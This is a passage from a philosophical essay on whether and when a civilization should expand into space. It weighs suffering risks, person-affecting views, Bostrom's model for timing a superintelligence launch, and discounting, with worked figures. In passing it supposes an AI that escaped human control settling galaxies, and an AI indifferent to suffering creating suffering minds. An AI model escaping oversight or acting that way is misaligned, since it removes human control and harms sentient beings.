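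q = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = 0.08.

If ten thousand years of reflection halved the chance of the bad future and raised the chance of a worthless one by the same amount, q would rise to 0.13. Raising the value of the good future from 0.3 to about 0.38 would have the same effect. At Ord's rate, waiting that long would lose two-millionths of the value of expanding. Lowering the chance of the bad future by one in six million would make up for that loss.

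Now suppose the bad future is worth −5, so that a one-in-six chance of it would cancel out a five-in-six chance of the best feasible future. The total falls to −0.32, and halving the chance of the bad future raises it only to −0.07. The fleet should not leave until that chance is below 3.6%.

| Chance of the bad future | q if it is worth −1 | q if it is worth −5 | q if it is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
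| 10% | 0.08 | −0.32 | −0.82 |
| 5% | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.32 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

When q is negative, delay is a benefit because it leaves fewer galaxies for the settlers to fill with misery. With no other risks or discounting, the stopping rule says to keep waiting while q′ > λq. Since λq is then negative, waiting is worthwhile even if values are getting very slightly worse. But the benefit is as small as the loss from delay when q is positive. A ten-thousand-year delay would reduce the expected harm by two parts in a million. To avoid most of the harm, the civilization would have to improve its plan or never carry it out.

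### How expansion could spread suffering

Not every *suffering risk*, or s-risk, would make q negative. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines s-risks as risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts. It gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023) uses the term only for futures in which lives are on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. In one case he discusses, two billion people on Venus have chronic lung problems after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable. If their lives are still worth living, the total view counts the settlement as better than an empty planet.

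Most of the suffering that these writers fear would come from indifference. Gottlieb points out that factory farms exist because people want meat and the cheapest way to produce it happens to cause suffering, not because people enjoy seeing chickens suffer. The civilization breeds burrowers for a similar reason.

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes digital versions of the same problem. An advanced civilization might run enormous numbers of programs that learn from reward and punishment, and some might resemble the brain's pain systems closely enough to suffer. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to estimate where aliens live, and the simulated animals might die as painfully as real ones. Military planners might simulate battles in enough detail to hurt the simulated soldiers. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an AI with no concern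 for suffering would create such minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals.

Gottlieb hopes that technology will let people have what they want without causing suffering. Raising cattle in a space colony is impractical, for example, so settlers would have a strong reason to perfect meat grown from cells. Such technology helps only where the painless method is also the convenient one. Better knowledge may not be enough either. Tomasik observes that many brilliant people know how farmed animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

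Settlers could also spread suffering by spreading nature. Many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, often painfully. If these lives are bad overall, seeding lifeless planets with ecosystems would multiply the harm. Tomasik thinks making planets habitable may not matter much, because it would take thousands of years and digital minds wouldn't need it. But a civilization could simulate wild nature on computers built from the material of almost any planet.

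How bad this would be depends on how much small animals count. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilization like today's spreads through space along with its farmed and wild animals. The expected value was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. With the square root, an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth as much as a human instead of a millionth. They have little confidence in the model's other assumptions and say that changing them could change the sign again.

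Cruelty is probably a rarer motive than indifference, but it could do more harm with the same resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that minds designed to suffer would produce much more misery than minds that were designed to work and suffered only as a side effect.

Tomasik puts the chance that human expansion would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured the rest could run far more minds, so total suffering would probably grow even if only a small proportion of them suffered. Tomasik deliberately leaves happiness out of this estimate, so it isn't the probability that q is negative.

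### War between settlements

The philosopher Torres argued in 2018 that expansion would expose humanity to catastrophic wars. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the argument, which starts from Hobbes's claim that people without a common government fall into war through competition, fear and the desire for a fearsome reputation. Torres thinks no government could keep the peace between star systems. Settlers would evolve into different species with different ways of thinking, communication would break down, and very long-range weapons would make deterrence unreliable.

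Distance makes a common government very hard to imagine. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on past empires, that a government can function only if messages can cross its territory in about three months or less. A message from the Sun to the nearest star would take at least 4.2 years.

But Philosophical Disquisitions argues that distant colonies which share no resources and seldom communicate have little reason to attack each other, and that a crowded Earth may be more dangerous. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive", while accepting that suffering risks belong in the discussion. Gottlieb argues that settlers who can deflect asteroids could also aim them at Earth, but that a network of bases across the solar system would be better at stopping natural impacts.

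Even a terrible war need not make q negative. A war that quickly killed everyone would bring q towards zero, because it would end their suffering along with their happiness. Conflict is more likely to take q far below zero if one side keeps victims alive and in pain to extort resources from the other.

### How much suffering should count

Someone who gives suffering extra weight may think a future is worse than nothing even if it contains more happiness than suffering. Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from the researcher David Althaus. If you could create a world in which x people live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely, what is the smallest x for which you would do so? Someone who answers 1,000 requires at least ten people in utopia for each person in agony.

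Let G be the expected amount of good in the future, B the expected amount of bad, and w the number of units of good needed to make up for one unit of bad. The expected value of expansion is positive if

G / B > w.

In the example of the fleet with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, G is 0.18 and B is 0.10 if the bad future's score of −1 includes no extra weight for suffering. G/B is then 1.8, so anyone with a higher w should think the expansion worse than nothing.

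In draft work that accounts for moral uncertainty, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. That would give the fleet's expansion a value between −0.22 and −0.82. He is less pessimistic about the real future, because he expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods. He also thinks suffering risks are hard to reduce, and suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority, though he is far from certain.

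The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists privately estimated that the future would contain a million units of happiness for every unit of suffering. It considers this ratio far too high, because there is so much about the future that nobody has thought of, but still expects the ratio to be above one, plausibly by quite a bit. A ratio of five would satisfy someone whose w is 4 but not someone whose w is 10.

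How much suffering a given amount of resources could produce also matters. In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman asked whether pain and pleasure take the same resources to produce. He imagined matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and other matter arranged to produce pain, which he called hedonium and dolorium, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Hedonium*. By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient. Evolution may have made the pain of a deadly injury stronger than the pleasure of sex, because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating, but people who design new minds need not copy this imbalance.

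If Shulman is right and the best feasible future consists of pleasure, a civilization that used the same resources to produce pain just as efficiently would have a value of about −1 if pain and pleasure count equally, or −w if pain counts w times as much. A value of −5 would then require a weight of at least 5 and either deliberate cruelty or an extraordinarily harmful accident. A 10% chance of that seems high.

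Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. Asking which takes less energy to produce may be like asking whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride. Knutsson also notes that hardware for producing pain could be easier to design and build than hardware for producing pleasure, even if it were no more energy-efficient. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* adds that competition could preserve the evolved imbalance between suffering and pleasure if intense suffering remains a good way to motivate minds.

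Equal efficiency wouldn't settle how much suffering should count, either. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who finds that suffering still seems to take moral priority over happiness when the happiness is clearly more intense. Defenders of equal weights can reply that evolution shaped such intuitions in response to the dangers our ancestors faced. But evolution also gave us a strong wish to keep existing, which could make us too ready to believe that happiness makes up for suffering.

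Some people think that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. On their view w has no finite value, and almost any large expansion is worse than nothing because someone in it will probably suffer extremely. This view is attractive because it avoids an uncomfortable implication of the total view, which ranks a world with billions of people in agony above a smaller world where everyone is blissful, provided the first world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. But refusing all such trade-offs implies that empty space would be better than billions of flourishing galaxies with one person in agony, which is also very hard to accept. People who hold that miserable lives count against an outcome but happy ones don't count in its favour can reach a similar conclusion.

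### What future people are likely to want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a general reason to expect a positive q. Future people will have powerful tools for getting what they want. If they think carefully about ethics, they will probably come to care about some of what we would care about after ideal reflection. If their values drift instead, they could want so many different things that they are unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. They will therefore create good things on purpose and bad things mostly by accident. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that expansion has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by wellbeing, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

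One weakness is that accidents may produce bad things more easily than good ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that more arrangements of matter would count as serious suffering than as highly valuable. The philosopher Thomas Hurka makes the related point that a world of intense but mindless pleasure may not be very good, while a world of intense pain would be very bad. If value is fragile, good futures are worth less than they seem, while bad futures remain just as bad. Suppose the fleet has a 60% chance of a future worth 0.05 instead of 0.3, and still has a 10% chance of one worth −1. Then q falls from 0.08 to −0.07.

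Future people might also get what they want and accept that it includes a great deal of suffering. A civilization that spreads through space probably thinks more life is good. Tomasik expects that if most people found a huge new source of computing power, they would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. These people could be kind by ordinary standards and still think that suffering was justified.

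### Waiting, staying home or hurrying

A risk of negative futures could justify waiting for better values, never expanding or leaving soon, depending on what else is true.

Waiting for better values makes sense if it lowers the chance of a bad future. Gottlieb, who tentatively favours settling space, allows that it may be better to wait until people are a little wiser. But the people most likely to cause a disaster may also be the least likely to listen to moral arguments. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* warns against relying on future people to avoid suffering risks by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that indifferent or malicious rulers wouldn't call off an expansion for moral reasons, while rulers good enough to call it off would probably have made the expansion fairly good. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9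 and 0.9, and later people's option to decide against expansion adds only 0.07.

Suppose that honest mistakes account for one percentage point of the fleet's 10% chance of disaster, and rulers who don't care account for the other nine. If waiting corrects only the mistakes, q rises from 0.08 to 0.09, and this gain is still far larger than the loss from delay. But if a long wait also raises the chance of disaster under indifferent rulers by two points, and lowers the chance of a worthless future by the same amount, q falls to 0.07 and the fleet should have left without waiting.

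The case for never expanding requires the stronger assumption that expansion will stay worse than nothing whatever the civilization learns. The alternative is a rule that ignores probabilities. Torres favours *maximin*, which says to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and concludes that the longer settlement is delayed, the better. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* stresses that nobody can reduce the risk of a dystopia in space to zero, so under maximin no amount of moral progress would be enough. But staying home has terrible worst cases too, and the rule is hard to follow. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that many everyday activities would also require extreme caution if far-fetched disasters counted so heavily.

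The case for staying home also assumes that there is little suffering elsewhere for settlers to relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future people might find some and reduce it, which could make expansion worthwhile even for someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering. In their rough estimate, they assume that future people will put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into harmful ones. If the ratio were 10 to 1, their estimate would favor not expanding.

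Opponents of expansion would also have to stop every group from ever settling space. Tomasik doubts they could do this without extreme measures and advises them to bargain instead. They could accept settlement in return for safeguards, such as agreements not to spread wildlife or run painful simulations.

Fear that worse settlers would get there first could instead be a reason to hurry. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other possible settlers, such as aliens or an AI that had escaped human control, to share less of what humans would value after reflection. Someone who expects human expansion to be bad might therefore still prefer it to the alternatives. Tomasik gives an example that counts only suffering. If human expansion is worth −0.5 and alien expansion −1, humans should expand if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the same region is above 50%. But evolution or a rogue AI might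 replace human compassion during the expansion. If there is an even chance of that, and the result would be as bad as alien expansion, human expansion is worth −0.75 and the chance of aliens has to be above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. He also suspects that minds created by humans might be more capable of suffering than those created by aliens, because they would be more like us.

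Distant rivals are a reason to expand eventually, but they barely affect the case for waiting ten thousand years. Even if rivals are only 0.4 billion light years apart, the wait would lose the fleet about 75 in a million of its galaxies to them. If they made those galaxies as bad as −5, the loss would be about 0.0004, while halving the fleet's own 10% chance of a future worth −1 would gain 0.05.

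A rival at home could do much more damage, because it could take everything. Suppose again that waiting would raise q from 0.08 to 0.13, but that a faction whose expansion would be worth −1 might seize the fleet in the meantime. If the chance of a seizure is above about 4%, the civilization should launch now, even with its present values.

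## Person-affecting views: whose loss is the delay?

When a galaxy recedes out of reach, the total view counts the lives people might have lived there as a loss. Person-affecting views consider only people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, and it's hard to see which of them is worse off because a distant galaxy stays empty. Someone who holds such a view may think that losing galaxies harms no one. They may still be in a great hurry, though, because people alive now could die during the wait.

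### Who counts

Most of these views start from the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues explain in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) that if a person can be better off only compared with an outcome in which they would also have existed, then creating a happy person is not better for that person and so doesn't make the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "neutral about making happy people".

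The narrowest person-affecting view counts only people alive today. A slightly wider version also counts people who will be born whichever option we choose. Jeff McMahan defends a more moderate version, which gives some weight to having happier people exist in place of less happy ones, but more weight to benefits for particular people. Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues call this the priority view in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (2019).

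For the waiting fleet, the two stricter versions soon have nearly the same implications. A launch would change where people work and whom they meet, so within a few generations the civilization would contain different people than it would have otherwise. Derek Parfit made this point about large policies in 1984, and it leads to the main objection to person-affecting views, the *non-identity problem*. In one of Parfit's examples, a society can ration its resources or use them all up, and using them up makes life better now but much worse later. After 200 years, entirely different people would be alive under each policy. Most people think it would be wrong to use up the resources. But the people living in the decline can't say that the policy harmed them if their lives are worth living, because they would never have been born without it.

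The same problem arises with settlers. Suppose a hasty plan would fill the galaxies with people whose lives are barely worth living, while a plan revised over ten thousand years would fill them with different people who have superb lives. The hasty plan makes none of its settlers worse off, since they would not have existed under the revised plan. A strict person-affecting view therefore removes much of the reason to wait, as well as the reason to hurry.

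Someone could accept this result. Doolabh and colleagues cite Rebecca Bennett, who argues that our reactions to such cases are matters of preference rather than morality. But their survey of 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon* suggests that few people see it that way. The readers chose between two ways of preventing disabilities caused by the Zika virus. Mosquito control protects children who would be born anyway, while contraception delays pregnancy, so that a different child is born later. Most readers preferred mosquito control, but two-thirds of those who did said the children's identity had not influenced them. In a separate thought experiment, most said that lowering future people's quality of life would be wrong and harmful even if it made no particular person worse off. The respondents were self-selected and half had graduate degrees, so they may not represent the wider public.

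### Happy lives and miserable lives

Being neutral about creating happy people seems to imply being neutral about creating miserable ones, which hardly anyone accepts. Many philosophers therefore adopt the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. One defence is that existing can make a person worse off than never existing, but can't make them better off.

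Without the asymmetry, a strict person-affecting view gives no reason against breeding trillions of new burrowers in other galaxies, because they would not otherwise exist. The asymmetry makes their misery count in full, while the happiness of everyone else in the settlements still counts for nothing. The fleet with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.3 and a 10% chance of one worth −1 had a value share of 0.08 on the total view. Under the asymmetry, the good future adds nothing, so the expected value is −0.1 or lower. If ten thousand years of reflection halved the chance of the bad future, the expected value would still be about −0.05 at best, so staying at home would be better.

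The asymmetry therefore supports waiting, but it also supports never leaving under most plans, since almost any large settlement would include some miserable lives. Some philosophers claim that the asymmetry should lead us to favour human extinction for the same reason, though Caviola and colleagues note that others dispute this. A launch could still be worthwhile if it brought large enough benefits to people who already exist.

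Reflection also has a benefit on these views that doesn't depend on the fleet. The burrowers at home already exist, so if they can suffer, they count in full on any version of these views that extends beyond human beings. A civilization that thought harder about them might set them free.

### What people say when asked

Caviola and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants to find out how people without philosophical training judge such questions. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated how much better or worse one more person would make it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. These scores are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, so the participants accepted neither neutrality nor the asymmetry.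 A second experiment, with 369 people, found the same pattern for an empty world and for one of ten billion people.

The economist Dean Spears found similar results in an earlier study, which asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that both the child's possible happiness and its possible suffering were relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone was.

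However, people give suffering extra weight when they judge a whole population. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants said on average that about 62% of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world at all, even when the happiness and suffering were equally intense. The most common answer was 51%, so many participants weighed the two almost equally.

In the experiment closest to space settlement, 789 people compared civilizations that would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets and no shortages. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million.

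These answers count against a strict person-affecting view, but they don't support the total view either. If extra happy people stop adding value once the population reaches about a billion, losing a distant galaxy forfeits almost no value. Some participants said they were worried about overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out, so part of the preference for smaller populations may come from participants not accepting the scenario.

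Wording also seems to matter a lot. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites related research in which people decided whether to press a button that would create a new world. On average they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The advocacy group suggests that people might demand a similar ratio for settling space, but acknowledges that studies would need to ask about this directly.

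### Why people now alive might want speed

Bostrom considered person-affecting views in the same 2003 paper in which he estimated the lives lost through delay. If nobody now alive will live long enough to use the resources of other galaxies, settling them does nothing for existing people. Extinction would still cut about 40 years from the average life. Bostrom considered that a terrible disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important aim among several.

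The conclusion changes if some people now alive could survive to benefit. Medicine might stop ageing, and Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this happening in our lifetimes below about 1%. He also argued that vast resources would be worth much to an individual. Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people of modest means, but Bostrom thought future technology might turn resources into greater mental capacity and enormously longer lives, and it isn't clear that people would ever have enough of these. Even a small chance of such a life could then be worth a great deal.

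On the total view, it's enough that humanity survives to settle the galaxies, whoever is alive by then. Someone who cares only about existing people also needs those people to live that long, so they have to weigh the risk that haste causes a disaster against the risk that existing people die of old age first.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) later modeled this balance for launching *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) rather than for settling space. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who have an average of about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

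Suppose first that the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and that a launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much life the technology adds. If people would live for only 60 more years instead of 1,400, it falls to 33%.

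If people can also wait while researchers make the system safer, the question is how long to wait. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, and let it shrink at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

years, or immediately if this is negative. The formula gives the following waits.

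| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 5 years |

Most of the waits are under ten years. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and if progress is slow, many people die while the system becomes only slightly safer. The long waits occur when the initial risk is high and progress is slow.

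In more detailed versions of the model, diminishing returns to extra years of life lengthen the wait somewhat, while discounting later years can lengthen or shorten it. In another version, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly ("swift to harbor", in Bostrom's words) and pause for months or a few years before using it widely ("slow to berth").

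The best date also differs from person to person. Old and sick people lose the most from a delay because they are the least likely to survive it, and people with poor lives have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. According to Bostrom, giving extra weight to the worst off therefore usually makes the best date earlier, while young and comfortable people have more reason to wait.

One simplification biases the model toward launching too early. It assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, so 2.5% of them die every year from the start. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of humanity. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. One more year of work then raises the chance of success from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%. That gain outweighs the actual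 0.75% chance of dying during the year, so people should wait, but the table gives launching now as the best choice because it uses 2.5%.

Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, digital minds and anything else he considers too exotic for a first treatment. Nobody fully controls the timing in practice, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or become a permanent ban.

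### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticises the paper. He objects to the choice to study only people alive today and to publish that analysis before one that includes future generations. He calls the paper's disclaimers a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means suggesting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He also complains that the model measures people's wellbeing rather than their preferences, and thinks few people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. The paper never mentions consent, but Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

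Bostrom answered similar complaints in online discussions of the paper. He said the person-affecting stance may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out separately, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments behave more as if they care about existing citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends, and pointed to nuclear waste rules designed for centuries ahead. The critic seems right, and the distinction matters because a small concern for the future can change the model's results a lot.

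Another critic tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, purely self-interested people should launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32%. People willing to make the 10% sacrifice could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

The same critic pointed out that the simple model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Most of us would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even though it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead. This answers the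 charge that he recommends such a gamble, but he also concedes that life expectancy leaves out much of what makes the gamble troubling.

Critics also complained that the paper gives too little attention to other ways of saving people now alive, such as ordinary research on ageing or preserving the brains of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make a longer wait reasonable. In his paper's example, ageing slows by 90% within five years. People could then spend 50 years on safety with less risk of dying first than over ten years at present death rates.

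### A cost that runs out

If people now alive would live far longer once a technology arrived, each year of delay would cause a loss far larger than λ. Each year, 0.75% of humanity dies, which is nearly 40 million times the share of reachable galaxies that Ord calculates a lone civilization loses. In the worked example of the stopping rule, reflection raises the value share by 0.4% in its first year. That gain easily justifies a year's delay if the loss is one galaxy in five billion, but not if it is 0.75% of the people whom the launch was meant to save.

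However, this loss barely grows after the first century, because almost everyone now alive will have died by then. For them, a wait of two hundred years is about as bad as one of ten thousand. The loss of galaxies, by contrast, is tiny in the first century but keeps growing for billions of years.

If launching would greatly extend lives, each generation born during the wait will want it to happen in time for them, so a reflection lasting ten thousand years would need the agreement of about 400 generations. Bostrom has the opposite worry, that the launch may never come if each successive group in charge is healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

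### Delaying medicine and delaying settlement

The deaths count against waiting only if launching would prevent them. A cure for ageing would work at home whether or not any probe had left for Andromeda. The civilization in the imagined case has already ended disease, so delaying the launch doesn't deprive anyone of treatment.

People alive at launch might also hope to benefit from distant galaxies by living to see them settled, but the journey to Andromeda takes at least 2.5 million years. Someone with a 1,400-year life expectancy has no realistic chance of surviving that long. To have even a one-in-three chance, a person would need a yearly risk of death of about one in 2.5 million, and at that risk the chance of dying during a ten-thousand-year wait would be only 0.4%. So people who can hope to see Andromeda settled would lose little by waiting. Travellers might instead spend the journey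 in suspension, but then they could also be suspended during the reflection.

A base elsewhere in the solar system might save people now alive from a disaster on Earth. Even the narrowest person-affecting view therefore gives a reason to build one soon, but no comparable reason to claim billions of galaxies.

The choice is hard when the same technology would make it possible both to save lives and to expand into space. If a superintelligence could cure ageing this year and also launch the fleet, people would die if we delayed it to wait for better values. People who care mainly about those now alive should then want it to work on the cure but delay the launch, which is possible only if someone can control what the superintelligence does and stop everyone else from launching.

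## Pure time preference and the price of waiting

Pure time preference gives a reason to hurry that lasts indefinitely, whereas the loss from delay to people alive today mostly ends after a century. Someone with a rate δ of 1% a year gives any happiness about 1% less weight for each year it is postponed, whoever enjoys it. The worked example of the stopping rule set δ at zero, but even a very small positive rate changes its answer substantially.

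### Other reasons to discount

Economists discount the future for several reasons, most of which don't apply to the fleet. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, organises them around an equation named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Suppose people give up some consumption now in order to have more later. The project is worthwhile if its yearly return is higher than

r = δ + ηg,

where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If g is 2% and η is 2, future goods lose 4% of their value a year even with δ at zero, simply because the people who get them will be richer. The economist William Nordhaus used these figures with a δ of 1%, which makes 5% in total. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used a total of 1.4%, of which δ was only 0.1%. Greaves traces nearly all of their disagreement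 about how much to spend on cutting emissions to the difference between 1.4% and 5%.

The growth term applies to goods. The value share q already measures value, so we should not reduce it further just because the settlers will be rich. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, doubts that time is a good stand-in for growth even in climate policy, where the horizons are far shorter than a journey to another galaxy.

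Money also loses value with delay because people could have invested it in the meantime. The fleet loses access to galaxies by waiting, but λ already includes that loss. A third reason to discount is the risk that people won't survive to enjoy a later benefit. Ord treats Stern's rate as an example of discounting for risk. In the stopping rule, the risk of catastrophe has its own term, h, so including it in δ would count it twice.

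### How long a wait can be worthwhile

If δ is above zero, waiting d years multiplies the value of expansion by exp(−(λ + δ)d), and q has to rise enough to make up for this. λ is negligible compared with any positive δ that economists use. If δ is 1% a year, q must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to make up for a wait of a century, about 22,000 for a millennium, and about 10⁴³ for ten thousand years.

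No amount of wisdom could do that, because a q of 1 already represents the best feasible future. A civilization that starts at q₀ can multiply its value share by at most 1/q₀, so no wait longer than

ln(1/q₀) / δ

can be worthwhile, however well the reflection goes. At 1% a year, this limit is about 230 years for a civilization that starts at 0.1, and five years for one that starts at 0.95.

The best wait is usually much shorter than the limit. In the worked example, q starts at 0.1 and approaches 0.5, and each year of reflection closes 0.1% of the remaining gap.

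| δ (yearly) | Best wait in the example | q at launch | Longest wait that could ever pay from q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,600 years | 0.5 | 2.3 billion years |
| 0.001% | 4,400 years | 0.495 | 230,000 years |
| 0.01% | 2,200 years | 0.45 | 23,000 years |
| 0.1% | 470 years | 0.25 | 2,300 years |
| 1% | none | 0.1 | 230 years |

As with the yearly risk h, waiting stops being worthwhile once δ exceeds 0.4%. That threshold depends on the pace of reflection. If reflection closed about 10% of the gap each year, perhaps because advanced AI sped it up, a civilization with a δ of 1% should wait about 22 years.

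If q is negative, discounting favours delay. At 1% a year, putting off a bad expansion for a century reduces the weight of the harm by 63%, even if the plan doesn't improve. Without discounting, the same delay would reduce the harm by only a few parts in a hundred million.

### What is left to hurry for

The same discount rate that counts heavily against waiting also makes distant galaxies nearly worthless. At 1% a year, a life lived in Andromeda when the fleet arrives, 2.5 million years from now, has about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷ times the weight of a similar life today. Even if the fleet filled all 20 billion reachable galaxies with 10³⁰ happy people each, their lives together would count for less than one second of one person's pleasure today. This would still be true at 0.01% a year.

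Someone with a δ of 1% could still be in a hurry to settle nearby stars. Suppose that stars are evenly spread, that each is worth the same when settlers reach it, and that craft travel at close to the speed of light. The stars reached in year t then contribute value in proportion to

t² × exp(−δt).

At 1% a year this peaks after 200 years, and stars within about 840 light years account for 99% of the total. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so almost all the value of expansion would lie in a small part of it.

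Discounting shrinks the harm from moral error in the same way. If the settlers of Andromeda breed trillions of burrowers that suffer all their lives, a civilization with a δ of 1% should care less about this than about one mild headache today. Burrowers at home still count in full, so the civilization would have good reason to correct its treatment of them, but almost none to check what its probes will build in other galaxies.

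The stopping rule also ignores what happens at home during the wait, which is no longer reasonable when δ is 1%. At that rate, the benefits of a fleet bound only for other galaxies would arrive so late that they would not justify even an afternoon of tedious work at home to launch it.

It is therefore hard to find a rate that gives distant galaxies much weight but makes a long wait not worthwhile. Lives in Andromeda keep even a third of their weight only if δ is no more than about one part in 2.5 million a year. At that rate, the best wait in the worked example is still about 7,600 years.

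### How impatience can delay a launch

Discounting can also favour waiting. Bostrom added discounting to his model of when to launch superintelligence, which counts only people alive now. If life after a successful launch is longer but no better, discounting makes the best launch date later, because it greatly reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the loss from dying soon in a failed launch.

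The effect can reverse if life after the launch is also better, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, their impatience outweighs their caution. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a case where the risk of catastrophe is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current level each year.

| Yearly discount rate | Later life no better | Later life twice as good | Later life ten times as good |
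|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 years | 9 years | 8 years |
| 1.5% | 12 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 3% | 15 years | 6 years | 5 months |
| 5% | 19 years | 5 years | launch now |

Without discounting, the quality of later life has almost no effect on how long to wait, because the extra centuries already far outweigh the life that people would have otherwise. At a 5% discount rate, whether to wait 19 years or not wait depends on that quality.

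The effect of discounting on the fleet decision similarly depends on what the civilization puts at risk and how soon the benefits come. Impatience is a reason to go if settling nearby stars would quickly create far more value than exists at home, but a reason to stay if a launch would endanger people at home for the sake of galaxies millions of years away.

### Arguments for counting later lives equally

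Ramsey, Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod, who all worked in economics, rejected pure time preference mainly on grounds of impartiality. Curing a headache does just as much good in one year as in another if the person and circumstances are the same.

Greaves describes two other arguments for a zero rate. In the first, Tyler Cowen imagines a woman who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and when she lives would not affect anyone else. Living later seems clearly better, but a positive δ can imply that it is worse.

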